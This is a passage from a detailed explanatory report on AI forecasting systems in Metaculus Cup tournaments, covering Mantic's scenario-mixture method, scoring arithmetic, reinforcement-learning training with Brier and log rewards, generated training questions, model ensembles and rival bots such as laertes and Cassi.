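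Outdated facts can also come from the model itself. If an official resigned after the model's training ended and the research summary doesn't mention it, the model may forecast as if the official were still in office. The usual sign is a forecast that doesn't change when other forecasters' do. Dates also matter when comparing forecasts. Bright Line Watch shows Mantic's forecasts from 16 June beside Metaculus probabilities from 11 August, so a gap may reflect eight weeks of news rather than a mistake in June.

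If several models read the same faulty summary, their forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error. De Neufville also finds that AI forecasters sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. The research agent may never search for one of two relevant facts, or the prediction model may have both and not combine them. Written reasoning helps to distinguish these cases because it shows whether the model had both facts.

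Misread resolution rules are harder to spot, because accurate research can still address the wrong question. Depending on the written criteria, "attack" in the Venezuela question could include a strike on a boat in international waters, or only a strike on Venezuelan soil. Suppose a summary had described a boat strike as an attack, the prediction model had given 95%, and the question had resolved No because only strikes on land counted. An entrant who stayed at 40% throughout would have finished about 248 points ahead of Mantic on that question, nearly three times the gap between Mantic and the leading human on 20 August.

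## Turning the evidence into a probability

After Mantic's research agents write up their findings, a language model turns the text into a probability. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, Mantic's March 2026 design handles questions of the form "Will X happen before date D?" by having the model describe when the event might happen. The percentage is then derived from that description, rather than requested from the model directly.

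Mantic doesn't say when it adopted this method, which may go back to the 2025 Cups.

### Scenarios and dates

The prediction model writes out its reasoning and then uses Mantic's tools to build a mixture model, which combines several probability distributions into one. The language model decides how many scenarios to include, how likely each one is (its weight), and when the event would happen if that scenario were true. Mantic instructs it to choose scenarios that represent different ways the event could come about. The forecast is then

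P(before D) = w₁F₁(D) + w₂F₂(D) + …

where w₁ is the weight of a scenario and F₁(D) is the chance that the event happens before D if that scenario is true. The weights add up to 1.

Mantic hasn't published the distributions behind any real forecast, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose two countries are negotiating a trade deal, and the question is whether they will sign it within 30 days. The deal may be almost ready, with a 2% chance of being signed each day. The talks may have stalled, with a 0.2% chance each day. Or one government may have privately decided never to sign.

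If the deal is almost ready, the chance that 30 days pass without a signing is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.545, so the chance of a signing is 45.5%. The same calculation with 0.998³⁰ gives 5.8% for stalled talks. Weighting these figures gives

0.3 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.058 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.17

| Scenario | Weight | Daily chance | Signed within 30 days | Signed within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost ready | 0.3 | 2% | 45.5% | 70.2% |
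| Stalled | 0.6 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| Never | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined forecast | 1 | | 17.1% | 27.9% |

Doubling the time raises the forecast from 17% to 28%, which is less than double. This is partly because the second half of the period only matters if the two governments haven't signed the deal in the first half. The rest of the difference comes from the scenarios. If the deal is almost ready, the governments will probably sign it early, so a month without a signing suggests that the talks have stalled. The forecast can never exceed 90%, however long the period, because the model assigned a 10% probability to "never".

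Forecasts for different dates are consistent because they come from the same curve. A signing within 30 days is also a signing within 60 days, so the curve never falls. The difference between the two forecasts, 10.7 percentage points, is the chance of a signing in the second month. A language model that answers the two questions separately could give 20% for 30 days and 15% for 60, which can't both be right. Consistency matters most to customers who want forecasts for several deadlines. Bright Line Watch, for example, lets readers filter the forecasts it collected from Mantic and two other companies by time horizon.

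The guarantee applies only within a single curve. If Mantic's system treats the 30-day and 60-day questions as separate jobs, each gets its own research and scenarios, and the answers can still conflict.

A consistent curve can also be wrong. If the model had given the almost-ready scenario a weight of 0.5 and the stalled one 0.4, the 30-day forecast would be 25% instead of 17%. Doubling the daily chance in the almost-ready scenario to 4% would have almost the same effect. Moving another 0.1 of weight from "stalled" to "never" would lower the forecast by only half a percentage point. In a contest with short deadlines, accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well the model estimates the almost-ready scenario's weight and daily chance.

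A constant daily chance isn't suitable for every event either. An invitation to join BRICS at the 2025 summit could come only at that meeting, so a sensible curve for that question would stay flat until the summit and jump when it took place. The language model sets the parameters of each distribution, but Mantic hasn't published which shapes are available. Mantic also hasn't measured how much the mixture alone adds to accuracy.

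### From reasons to a number

The rationale for one of Mantic's 2025 forecasts is an example of its reasoning. The question was whether Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would appear in public in Iran before 14 July 2025. Israel had attacked Iran on 13 June, and Khamenei was in hiding.

Mantic's system started from how often Khamenei had appeared in public in the past. He usually did so two to four times a month, which made at least one appearance in any 28-day period very likely. The system then considered what the war had changed. The government had a strong reason to show him, because rumours of his death were circulating. But he might be injured or ill, or his guards might rule out any public event. The system concluded that the chance of an appearance was well below the historical rate but still high. Its forecasts varied during June, with a median of 70%.

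The published extracts don't include scenario weights, but a rough calculation can approximate them. If Khamenei appeared at random, twice a month on average, the chance of at least one appearance in 28 days would be about 85%. At four times a month, it would be about 98%. If there were only two scenarios, one in which he behaved as usual and one in which he stayed hidden throughout, a forecast of 70% would imply a 17% to 28% chance that he stayed hidden. The community prediction of about 25% would imply at least a 70% chance. The two forecasts could therefore rest on the same estimate of his usual habits and differ only in how much the war was assumed to have changed them.

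Khamenei attended a religious event in Tehran on 5 July. One appearance can't show that 70% was the right probability, but readers can see from the rationale which part of the reasoning they disagree with. For example, someone who knew more about his security could argue for a different chance that he would stay hidden without questioning the rest of the reasoning.

A model's written reasons aren't always what produced its answer, and Mantic chose which extracts to show. Bright Line Watch offers a less selective sample. It published each company's reasoning, changing only the formatting, and kept questions on the page after they resolved or Metaculus annulled them. Mantic's forecasts there all come from a single day, so they don't show how its system updates its forecasts over time.

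### Numbers instead of dates

Some Cup questions ask for a quantity, so the system has to produce a whole probability curve. Mantic hasn't explained how its prediction model builds the curve for these questions, but a forecast about Meta's earnings suggests why scenarios help here too.

The question was what Meta's first reported earnings per share after September 2025 would be. The previous four quarters had ranged from $6.03 to $7.96, and both Mantic and the Metaculus community centred their forecasts on roughly $6.50 to $7.50. Mantic had also found that a new US tax law would raise Meta's tax rate that quarter, so it assigned a higher probability to a very poor result than the community, which assigned almost none. Meta reported $1.05 after a large one-off tax charge.

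If there is a 90% chance of earnings near $7 and a 10% chance of earnings near $1, the forecast curve should have two separate humps. A single smooth hump is a bad description because the average, $6.40, is not a likely result in either case. Metaculus scores a numeric forecast by the height of the curve at the true value, so if earnings turn out to be near $1, even a low hump there scores far better than a curve close to zero.

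A wide curve can help even when nobody foresaw the reason for a surprise. On a July 2025 question about revised UK payroll figures, the community gave a rise of more than 20,000 jobs a 3% chance, and Mantic gave it 15%. Mantic's system had noted that the statistics office described the initial estimate as more uncertain than usual, and that large early losses in this series often shrink on revision. The outcome was a rise of 132,000, far outside the likely range in both forecasts, but Mantic had put five times as much probability on a rise of more than 20,000.

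### Updating during a season

A correct forecast can go out of date within days even if nothing happens. In the trade example, the chance of a signing by day 60 starts at 27.9%. If there is no signing or other news, it should fall to 20% by day 15, 13% by day 30 and 6% by day 45. It falls because less time remains and because each uneventful day makes it less likely that the deal was almost ready.

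Following that curve makes a large difference to a forecaster's score in the Cup. If the countries don't sign, a forecaster who enters 27.9% on the first day and never updates it will finish about 18 points behind one who keeps lowering the forecast. The forecaster who updates does worse if the countries sign late in the period, but scores higher on average if the curve is right.

Mantic's system can make these adjustments every day, as it did on the Chinese solar question. Mantic hasn't disclosed whether the model's input includes its earlier forecasts, or whether the system runs daily on every Cup question.

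Mantic's Venezuela forecast changed more than the percentages suggest, because the time left was shrinking. From mid-September, when American warships were gathering in the Caribbean and had begun to strike boats, Mantic put the chance of a US attack before 2026 at about 30%. By mid-October the forecast was 54%, and the time remaining had fallen from about 108 days to 78. If the risk were the same every day, 30% over 108 days would be about 0.33% a day, and 54% over 78 days would be 1% a day. The implied daily risk had therefore tripled, while the forecast had less than doubled.

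The community forecast rose from about 20% to 40% over the same weeks and reached about 50% in late October. With roughly 66 days left, 50% also implies a risk of about 1% a day. By this measure, the community reached Mantic's view of the danger about two weeks after Mantic did. By then, commenters had pointed to the military buildup and other signals that Mantic's system had already found.

Early differences between forecasts can be worth more points than they appear. In September, Mantic forecast 30% and the community forecast 20%. That gap was worth 41 points for as long as it lasted, because 30% is one and a half times 20%. The wider gap in October, 54% against 40%, was worth only 30 points because 54% is 1.35 times 40%.

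On the Revolut question, the system's forecast moved in the other direction. In mid-May 2025, Mantic and the community both gave about a 65% chance that the company's UK banking restrictions would end before 26 July. Two earlier online banks, Monzo and Starling, had completed the same process within a year. By mid-June Mantic's forecast was 5%. Its system had given those precedents less weight because Revolut was much larger and more complicated, and it had found a statement by Revolut's finance chief that he expected approval "later this year". The statement was evidence that Revolut would get its full licence, but probably not by July. A model that estimates when an event will happen, and not only whether it will, is less likely to mistake such a statement for evidence that the event will happen by the deadline.

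Frequent reruns can also lower the score, because language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice and a new forecast may change when the evidence hasn't. Suppose the right probability is 70% and the system alternates between 60% and 80%. It will score about 2.5 points less on average than if it had stayed at 70%. Over fifty questions that adds up to about 125 points, more than the gap between Mantic and the leading human on 20 August. Actual fluctuations may well be smaller, and some of the movement in the Khamenei forecasts must have come from news about the war. Averaging several runs removes much of this noise, but Mantic hasn't said how many runs went into each Cup forecast.

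### Does it follow the crowd?

Shevlane argues that Mantic's system tends not to follow the crowd. People on a forecasting site can usually see what others think, and many stay close to it. Eclibra similarly says that people settle on a convenient story, while the system treats that story as one hypothesis among several. This fits the March design, in which the prediction model has to describe different scenarios before it gives a probability.

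A forecaster has to disagree with the community to earn a high peer score, but disagreeing helps only if the forecaster is right often enough. For example, a bot might forecast 60% when the community forecast is 40%. On average, the bot scores about 8 points more than an entrant who copies the community if 60% is the right probability, and about 8 points less if 40% is right.

Mantic hand-picked the examples on its website of its disagreements with the community. Its result over the whole Fall 2025 Cup is better evidence. According to Thinking Machines Lab's March post, Mantic beat the community prediction, which an entrant that merely copied that prediction could hardly have done.

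The system may still get some help from the crowd. Mantic hasn't said whether it removes the community prediction or betting-market odds from what its agents read. News stories about elections and wars often quote such odds, so a research summary may include them unintentionally. In any case, a sensible forecaster would use good odds. Measuring the system's independence would require all of its forecasts for a season, with their dates, and the community prediction at the time of each one.

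Bots may also tend to agree with one another. Mantic found in March that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, make similar predictions. Two companies that use the same models could therefore both disagree with the human forecasters and make the same mistake.

### Which models Mantic has used

Mantic has relied mainly on other companies' language models and has switched models as new ones have come out. According to press coverage of the Summer 2025 Cup, its system included models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Mantic says it achieved its results in both 2025 Cups without fine-tuning, that is, without training any of the models further for forecasting.

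The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Eclibra wrote in October that Mantic's blog mentions GPT-6, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also wrote that Mantic has fine-tuned some of its models. Eclibra is not very reliable, and it is so far the only source for the two model names. Even if the blog does mention these models, Mantic may only have tested them or compared its own system with them.

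| Date | Models | What Mantic did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models | Entered the Cup, without fine-tuning |
| Fall 2025 | Off-the-shelf models, not named | Entered the Cup, without fine-tuning |
| March 2026 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, alongside Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and others | Tested them on past questions |
| May to September 2026 | Undisclosed | Entered the Summer 2026 Cup |
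| October 2026 | GPT-6 and Kimi K3, according to Eclibra | Mentioned them on its blog; their use is unclear |
| November 2026 | Fine-tuned Inkling 2 Small | Made forecasts about S&P 500 companies, after the Cup |

Mantic can't have used Kimi K3 for the whole tournament. The Cup was already well under way when Astral Codex Ten looked at its intermediate results on 2 July, and Kimi K3 came out after that. Mantic could have added it for the last part of the season.

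Mantic hasn't disclosed which models made its summer forecasts, how it combined them if it used several, or whether it changed them during the season. It also hasn't confirmed that the entry still used the scenario mixture. Off-the-shelf models from the leading companies probably did at least part of the forecasting, as they had in 2025. In Thinking Machines Lab's November post, Mantic was still running a group of such models through its own system to produce what it called a strong reference forecast. Mantic may also have used a model it had trained itself, since by March it had one that forecast about as well as the best models it could rent.

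## Training models to forecast

AI companies train their models mainly to write, code and answer questions. As far as Mantic knows, nobody had trained the leading models specifically to forecast before it tried. Mantic has published two experiments, one in March 2026, before the Summer Cup, and one in November, after it. Both use reinforcement learning on events whose outcomes Mantic already knows.

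### The March experiment

For the experiment described in Thinking Machines Lab's March post, Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Will X happen before date D?". Mantic used language models to write the questions, which date from August 2024 to December 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff. Of the models Mantic could train on Tinker, only Kimi K2.5 forecast better before training, and gpt-oss-120b was cheaper and faster.

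Training changed only the prediction model, which worked from stored research and so couldn't raise its score by searching better. Each round worked like this:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts at a question, all from the same stored research. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the attempts reason differently and usually end with different probabilities.
2. Each attempt earns a reward based on its Brier score. The smaller the squared error, the higher the reward.
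3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference is called the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment.

Suppose there are only four attempts, with forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.075. The 90% attempt's score is 0.065 better than the average, and the 60% attempt's is 0.085 worse. The table also shows the advantages if the event doesn't happen.

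| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Advantage | Brier score if it doesn't | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.085 | 0.36 | +0.215 |
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.015 | 0.49 | +0.085 |
| 80% | 0.04 | +0.035 | 0.64 | −0.065 |
| 90% | 0.01 | +0.065 | 0.81 | −0.235 |

When a single question resolves Yes, training pushes the model towards 90%, even if 90% was overconfident. Over many similar questions, these pushes partly cancel out. If such events happen 75% of the time, the average advantage is +0.01 for forecasts of 70% and 80%, and −0.01 for 60% and 90%, so the model gradually moves towards the right probability.

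Subtracting the average serves much the same purpose here as in the Cup's peer score. On an easy question, all eight attempts earn a high reward, so training would reinforce all of them, including the worst, if the average were not subtracted.

The usual version of this method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mantic left that step out. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, also left it out, because it interferes with the incentive to report honest probabilities. In the four forecasts above, rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence in that case more than it shrinks the gain when the event happens. With a true chance of 75%, the 90% forecast would then have the highest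 average advantage of the four, and the model would learn to exaggerate.

### Why Mantic preferred the Brier score

Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score as the reward than with the log score, even though Metaculus scores the Cup with logarithms. Mantic suggests this is because the Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, while the log score has no lower limit.

Suppose seven attempts forecast 5%, one forecasts 0.1%, and the event happens. Under the Brier score, the 0.1% attempt has an advantage of about −0.08, which is smaller than some of the advantages in the table. Under the log score, its advantage is about −3.4, more than four times the largest advantage that score would give any of the four forecasts in the table. With the log score, one surprising question can therefore outweigh many ordinary ones in the same adjustment. Mantic used batches of 64 and found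 that larger batches also tended to destabilize training.

Turtel and colleagues got good results with both scores. They trained the same model, also on Tinker and with eight attempts per question, but on their own set of 7,076 news questions. Over three training runs with each reward, the models trained on the log score were slightly more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.1651 against 0.1662. The researchers limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so no valid forecast could get a log score below −6.9. That limit may have prevented the instability that Mantic saw, though the example above shows that large pushes are still possible within it. The choice between the two scores seems to matter much less for accuracy than whether the model is trained at all.

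The Brier score also works well with small groups of attempts. When a model practises mathematics problems, all eight answers may be wrong, and the model then learns nothing because every attempt gets the same reward. Two forecasts get the same Brier score only if they give the same probability, so eight attempts nearly always include some better and some worse ones.

### From 38.6 to 45.8

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's average baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on unseen questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament. This moved it from behind all the leading models in the comparison to marginally ahead of the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

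A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of 65% would get a baseline score of 38.6, and one who always gave it 69% would get 45.8. In the Cup's units, that improvement equals about 5 peer points per question, or 250 over fifty yes-or-no questions that the forecaster covers in full. On 20 August 2026, 250 points would have been nearly half of Mantic's total. But the trained model scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro, which Mantic could already rent, so simply replacing the best rented model with its own would hardly have changed Mantic's Cup score.

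The same training added only 3 points when the model lacked Mantic's research and its tools for building scenario mixtures. One likely reason is that a model with little evidence has little to learn from its mistakes. If none of the eight attempts has evidence that warships are gathering off a coast, the attempt that forecasts an attack most confidently is probably just the luckiest, and rewarding it teaches the model nothing useful. A model that has the evidence can learn how much weight to give it.

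Most of the gains that Turtel and colleagues measured fall between Mantic's gains of 3 and 7 points. Their models received summaries of news articles with the questions but didn't have Mantic's tools. They compared five rewards, including the Brier and log scores. When the results are converted to baseline points, four of the five trained models improved by about 4.5 to 6.5 points, and the other by less than 1. Three of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the dataset, so they too have a commercial interest in the subject. But they don't work for Mantic, and they tested the models on 965 questions that they had kept out of training.

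They also estimated that well over half of the improvement came from a reduction in systematic bias, meaning forecasts that are too high or too low overall. The rest came from better use of information and less random variation, in proportions that depended on the reward. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Only 28.5% of the test questions had resolved Yes, so they probably learned in part that most things people ask about don't happen. Mantic's model may have learned this too, since only 18.8% of the equivalent questions in the previous tournament had resolved Yes. But that can't easily explain the whole gain, because a model can learn it without research, and Mantic's model without research gained only 3 points.

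Mantic's test has a weakness because some training questions were from late 2025, after the test questions, which were from spring 2025. A stored research summary from November could easily include events from May. The model had no access to those summaries during the test, but it might have retained a few facts from training on them. The effect is probably small, because this kind of training reinforces the model's own reasoning and doesn't teach it to reproduce the documents it is given. Training only on questions that resolved before April 2025 would have avoided the problem but left much less data.

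Mantic also chose the spring tournament over a more recent one from autumn 2025. It considered the autumn questions lower in quality because they separated strong forecasters from weak ones less clearly. That is a reasonable criterion, but results from both tournaments would have been more convincing.

### Models that err differently

Mantic next looked for the best ensemble, a forecast that combines several models. It allowed five samples, where a sample is one run of one model. The best ensemble used two samples from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it beat each model used alone.

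The gain from averaging depends on how far apart the forecasts are. For two forecasts p and q, the Brier score of their average is

average of the two Brier scores − ((p − q)/2)²

Suppose one model forecasts 80%, another forecasts 60%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. Averaging the forecasts themselves gives 70%, which scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is the square of half the gap between the forecasts, and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. If both models forecast 70%, averaging brings no improvement. So when several models are equally accurate, the best one to average with a given model is the one whose forecasts differ most from its own.

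The trained model was more useful to the ensemble than its narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro suggests, because its forecasts differed more from Gemini's than those of most leading models did. The same was true of Grok 4, and both were about as accurate as the others. Mantic measured each model's value by removing it and finding the best ensemble of those that remained. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score most, followed by removing the trained model. Removing any of the others lowered it little or not at all. In a mixture of the trained model, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the best weights were 56%, 26% and 18%.

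Mantic appears to have chosen these weights on the same test questions it used to score the ensembles. Weights chosen this way reflect chance patterns in those questions as well as the models' real strengths, so the exact percentages mean little. The two models' places at the top are probably more reliable, because the trained model also received about half the weight when Grok 4 replaced GPT-5 in the mixture.

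Part of the benefit comes from running any model more than once, which requires no new model or research. Turtel and colleagues sampled each of their models five times per question. Taking the median of the five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's log score by about 0.016 compared with single forecasts. This equals about 1.6 peer points per question, or nearly 80 over fifty questions.

### One agent for research and prediction

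In the March design, training could teach the model to use evidence but not to find it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) identifies the same limitation in earlier forecasting work. Researchers either fixed the evidence before training or let the model search only after training, so the reward never affected how it searched.

Mantic removed this limitation in the experiment it published on 24 November. A single agent receives a question, searches sources available by the forecast date, runs its own calculations in code and submits a probability distribution. Each attempt now includes both the searches and the reasoning. If an agent checks a shipping ministry's latest bulletin and forecasts better than the rest of its group, training makes both the search and the conclusion more likely.

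The agent is a further-trained version of Inkling 2 Small. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the model has 594 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, but uses only 17 billion at a time, so it takes little compute to run for its size. The company released it on 5 November, two months after the Cup ended. Mantic published its results nineteen days later, so either the training was quick or Mantic had early access to the model.

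Agents that search take much longer per attempt than a model that reads a stored summary, and some attempts take longer than others. Mantic therefore trained asynchronously, so new attempts could run while the program updated the model. It reports that this and a training method called StableReinforce together made experiments run three times as fast.

### Finding enough questions

In Thinking Machines Lab's November post, Mantic counted about 848,000 questions with numerical answers that had resolved in 2026 on Metaculus and two betting markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, but very few were useful to it for training.

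| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All numerical questions resolved in 2026 | 848,000 |
| After removing duplicates | 304,000 |
| After removing sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices | 6,600 |
| After removing trivial questions, such as video views or next-day prices | 3,900 |

Mantic kept fewer than one in 200 of the questions. Sports, weather and cryptocurrency prices alone made up about 98% of the questions left after it removed duplicates.

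Mantic made up the shortage by having language models write 45,000 questions from news stories. One question is how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry will report as remaining in the Persian Gulf, based on its latest figure as of 30 June 2026. It resembles the Cup's questions because the answer depends on politics but the ministry publishes an exact figure.

Mantic hasn't published a breakdown of how many generated questions it discarded. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how a similar process produced OpenForesight, a public dataset. The researchers started with 248,321 news articles and had one language model write up to three questions about each, which produced about 745,000 questions. A different model checked that the article settled the answer, that the question was about the future and that the answer was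 unambiguous, and 40% passed. After the researchers chose the best question for each article and applied further filters, 52,183 questions remained, or 7% of those generated.

More than 40% of the questions chosen at one stage contained their own answer, despite instructions to avoid this. A model that trains on such questions can score well by copying the answer from the text. When the researchers skipped the step that removes leaked answers, training made the model worse at forecasting. When they removed leaks but skipped the other checks, the model needed three times as much data and computing to reach the same performance. A later version of the paper, *Curating the Future*, also reports that performance falls if the model trains directly on the unfiltered questions. Mantic's 45,000 questions are therefore useful only if its filters are good.

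There is some evidence that the agent learned more than the habits of Mantic's question writer. As training went on, its scores rose on generated questions that Mantic had held back and on public questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi. Learning those habits alone would not have improved its scores on the public questions.

The two projects made opposite choices about numerical answers. Chandak and colleagues removed them and kept short text answers, usually names of people or places. They avoided yes-or-no questions because a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of being right, and when it is, training reinforces the bad reasoning. Mantic's March experiment had used only yes-or-no questions. Numerical answers reduce the problem by showing how close a forecast was. If the ministry reports 14 vessels, the outcome distinguishes a forecast centred on 15 from one centred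 on 25, while a question about whether the number will fall below 30 might not.

OpenForesight is also the clearest independent evidence that training of this kind works. Chandak and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In tests on events from May to August 2025, the trained model matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and in how well its probabilities agreed with the outcomes.

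The reward combined the Brier score with a bonus for the right answer. The model's probabilities became less reliable when it was trained on the bonus alone, and it explored too little on hard questions when trained on the Brier score alone. This may be because, under the scoring formula, naming the right person with a probability of only 5% earns about 0.1, while a wrong name at 5% loses almost nothing, so the reward does little to encourage the search for a better guess.

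### When luck decides the reward

A forecaster who reasons well can still score worse than an overconfident one. Mantic illustrates this by simulating 250 outcomes from a known distribution and comparing a forecast that matches the distribution exactly with an overconfident one. The overconfident forecast gets the better log score 60% of the time, but it does much worse the rest of the time, so the accurate forecast is ahead by an average of 1.16, equivalent to 116 peer points.

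During training, the model sees only one outcome for each question, so its score depends partly on luck. Comparing attempts within a group doesn't remove this luck, because all the attempts are scored against the same outcome. The luck averages out over enough questions, but good questions are scarce and each attempt now includes a whole research session.

Mantic's solution is to base only part of the reward on what happened. The other part comes from a reference forecast, which Mantic makes by running several leading models through its own system on the same question. The agent's forecast earns the log score it would get on average if the reference probabilities were correct. If w is the weight on the actual outcome and p is the agent's forecast, a mixture of this kind is

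reward = w × (log score of p on the actual outcome) + (1 − w) × (expected log score of p under the reference)

The four forecasts from earlier show the effect. Suppose the reference is 70% and the two parts have equal weight. This table uses the log score throughout, as Mantic did in November.

| Forecast | Outcome only: happens | Outcome only: doesn't | Mixed: happens | Mixed: doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
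| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | −0.09 | +0.31 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | +0.05 | −0.45 |

If the event happens, the 90% attempt no longer scores clearly higher than the 80% attempt, because the reference counts against it. The gap between the 90% attempt's results when the event happens and when it doesn't also halves, so luck has half as much influence on what the model learns.

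With the mixed reward, however, the agent can learn to correct the reference's mistakes only partly. The forecast that scores best on average is w times the true probability plus (1 − w) times the reference. If the true probability is 40%, the reference is 60% and the weights are equal, that forecast is 50%.

This could also make the agent less useful in an ensemble. The March model was worth including because its forecasts differed from those of the leading models, and rewarding an agent for agreeing with such models tends to reduce that difference. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a company selling cheap forecasts in bulk, but less attractive for a contest entry that already includes the leading models.

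*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) goes further, ignoring outcomes altogether and treating the Polymarket price as the true probability. In the formula above, w is 0 and the market is the reference. After training on only 512 heavily traded questions, small Qwen 2.5 models beat the much larger Sonnet 3.5 when both had the same few paragraphs of research. This method trains a model to imitate the market and doesn't directly reward it for finding the market's errors.

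### Accuracy and cost

Mantic reports that the finished agent is roughly as accurate as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on its medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic ran the test itself, on 200 numerical questions from Metaculus, Polymarket, Kalshi and its own platform. All the prediction dates were after 15 September 2026, Inkling 2 Small's knowledge cutoff. Some training questions were older, such as the one about ships in the Persian Gulf, so the agent may have learned to recall answers, but that would not have helped it in the test.

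Two hundred questions are enough to rule out a large difference between the two models but not a moderate one. If the gap between their log scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, the average gap over 200 questions has a margin of error of about 0.07, or 7 peer points per question. Two systems that are "roughly as accurate" in this test can therefore still finish far apart in a tournament, because a gap of 7 points per question adds up to 350 points over fifty Cup questions, more than half the leader's total on 20 August.

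The test also covers only short-term forecasts, because it had to fit into the ten weeks between the model's cutoff and Mantic's post. That suits the Cup, where questions last four months at most. The test is much weaker evidence of how accurate the 100,000 forecasts about companies' revenue and earnings in 2027 will be, and those forecasts are the product the agent was meant to make possible.

The saving matters a great deal for that product. If a forecast from Fable 5.2 cost a dollar, 100,000 forecasts would cost $100,000, while the agent would make them for less than $7,000. Covering every Cup question daily would take about 7,200 forecasts, so the agent would save less than $7,000 over the season. A company with millions in funding would gladly pay that much more for a slightly better chance of winning.

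Afifi and colleagues got a similar result with a much smaller model. They trained a version of Qwen3.5 that uses 3 billion parameters at a time on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, with a Brier reward and an agent that did its own research. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is too small to mean much, but the trained model cost only about 5% as much, which makes Mantic's figure of one fifteenth more believable. They have released their questions and the record of every attempt, so other researchers can check the work.

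### Was a trained model in the Cup?

The November agent came too late, and Mantic hasn't said whether it entered any other model that it had trained.

Mantic had good reason to include a trained model, because its own tests, reported in March, showed that an ensemble performed better with the model than without it. That model could only handle yes-or-no questions with a deadline, while the Cup also includes questions answered with a number or a choice from a list. But Mantic wrote in March that it was already training models on those types, and gave economic indicators and election results as examples.

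On the other hand, the trained model had only just caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models kept coming out. An old model that forecasts differently can still help an ensemble, but not if it falls too far behind. Mantic's choice of reference forecast in November also suggests that it didn't rely mainly on its own models. If its own models had been clearly better than the rented ones by then, Mantic would probably have used them for the reference.

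Mantic therefore most likely entered an ensemble of mostly rented models, perhaps with one trained to forecast. Even a small contribution from the trained model could have affected the ranking, because one extra peer point per question adds about fifty points over a season, and on 20 August Mantic was 54.6 points behind the second-best human.

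## How the other bots worked

In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Cup, according to de Neufville. Their developers could rent most of the same language models as Mantic. If these bots did about as well as Mantic's with much simpler programs, Mantic's research tools, scenario mixtures and training may matter less in a contest than its own tests suggest.

### laertes

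The bot laertes led the Cup on 20 August, but there seems to be no public account of how it works or who built it. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* places it among the ten best bots on the 198 questions that only bots answered in early 2026. It was outside the top ten over all 297 questions in that contest.

It may have done better in the Cup than in FutureEval because it updates its forecasts often and well. The Cup rewards this, but FutureEval doesn't because its questions stayed open for only 90 minutes. The difference could also be due to luck.

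To enter FutureEval, the maker of laertes had to accept a ban on human involvement and post the reasoning behind each forecast in a comment. Those comments would be the best starting point for reconstructing the bot's design. The ban is a FutureEval rule, and it isn't known whether the makers of laertes or the other leading bots ever adjusted a Cup forecast by hand.

### Cassi

The account in fourth place on 20 August, cassi, presumably belongs to Cassi AI, whose system also competes on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The benchmark's organizer outlines the method in Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026:

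1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency.
3. Several language models make forecasts.
4. Another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The basic design had not changed since January, though Cassi had improved how the system gathers and organizes information. The outline omits the names and number of the models, and the Cup entry may have differed from the ForecastBench one.

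The first two steps resemble Mantic's research stage. The last step differs because the ensembles Mantic tested in March combined the models' forecasts without weighing the reasons for them. Suppose four models put the chance that a minister will leave office this month at 20%, 25%, 25% and 90%. The fourth model found an announced resignation but missed that it takes effect next month. The average is 40% and the median is 25%. A model that reads all four explanations can notice the date and ignore the 90% forecast. It could do this even if three of the four models had made the same mistake, in which case the median would also be wrong.

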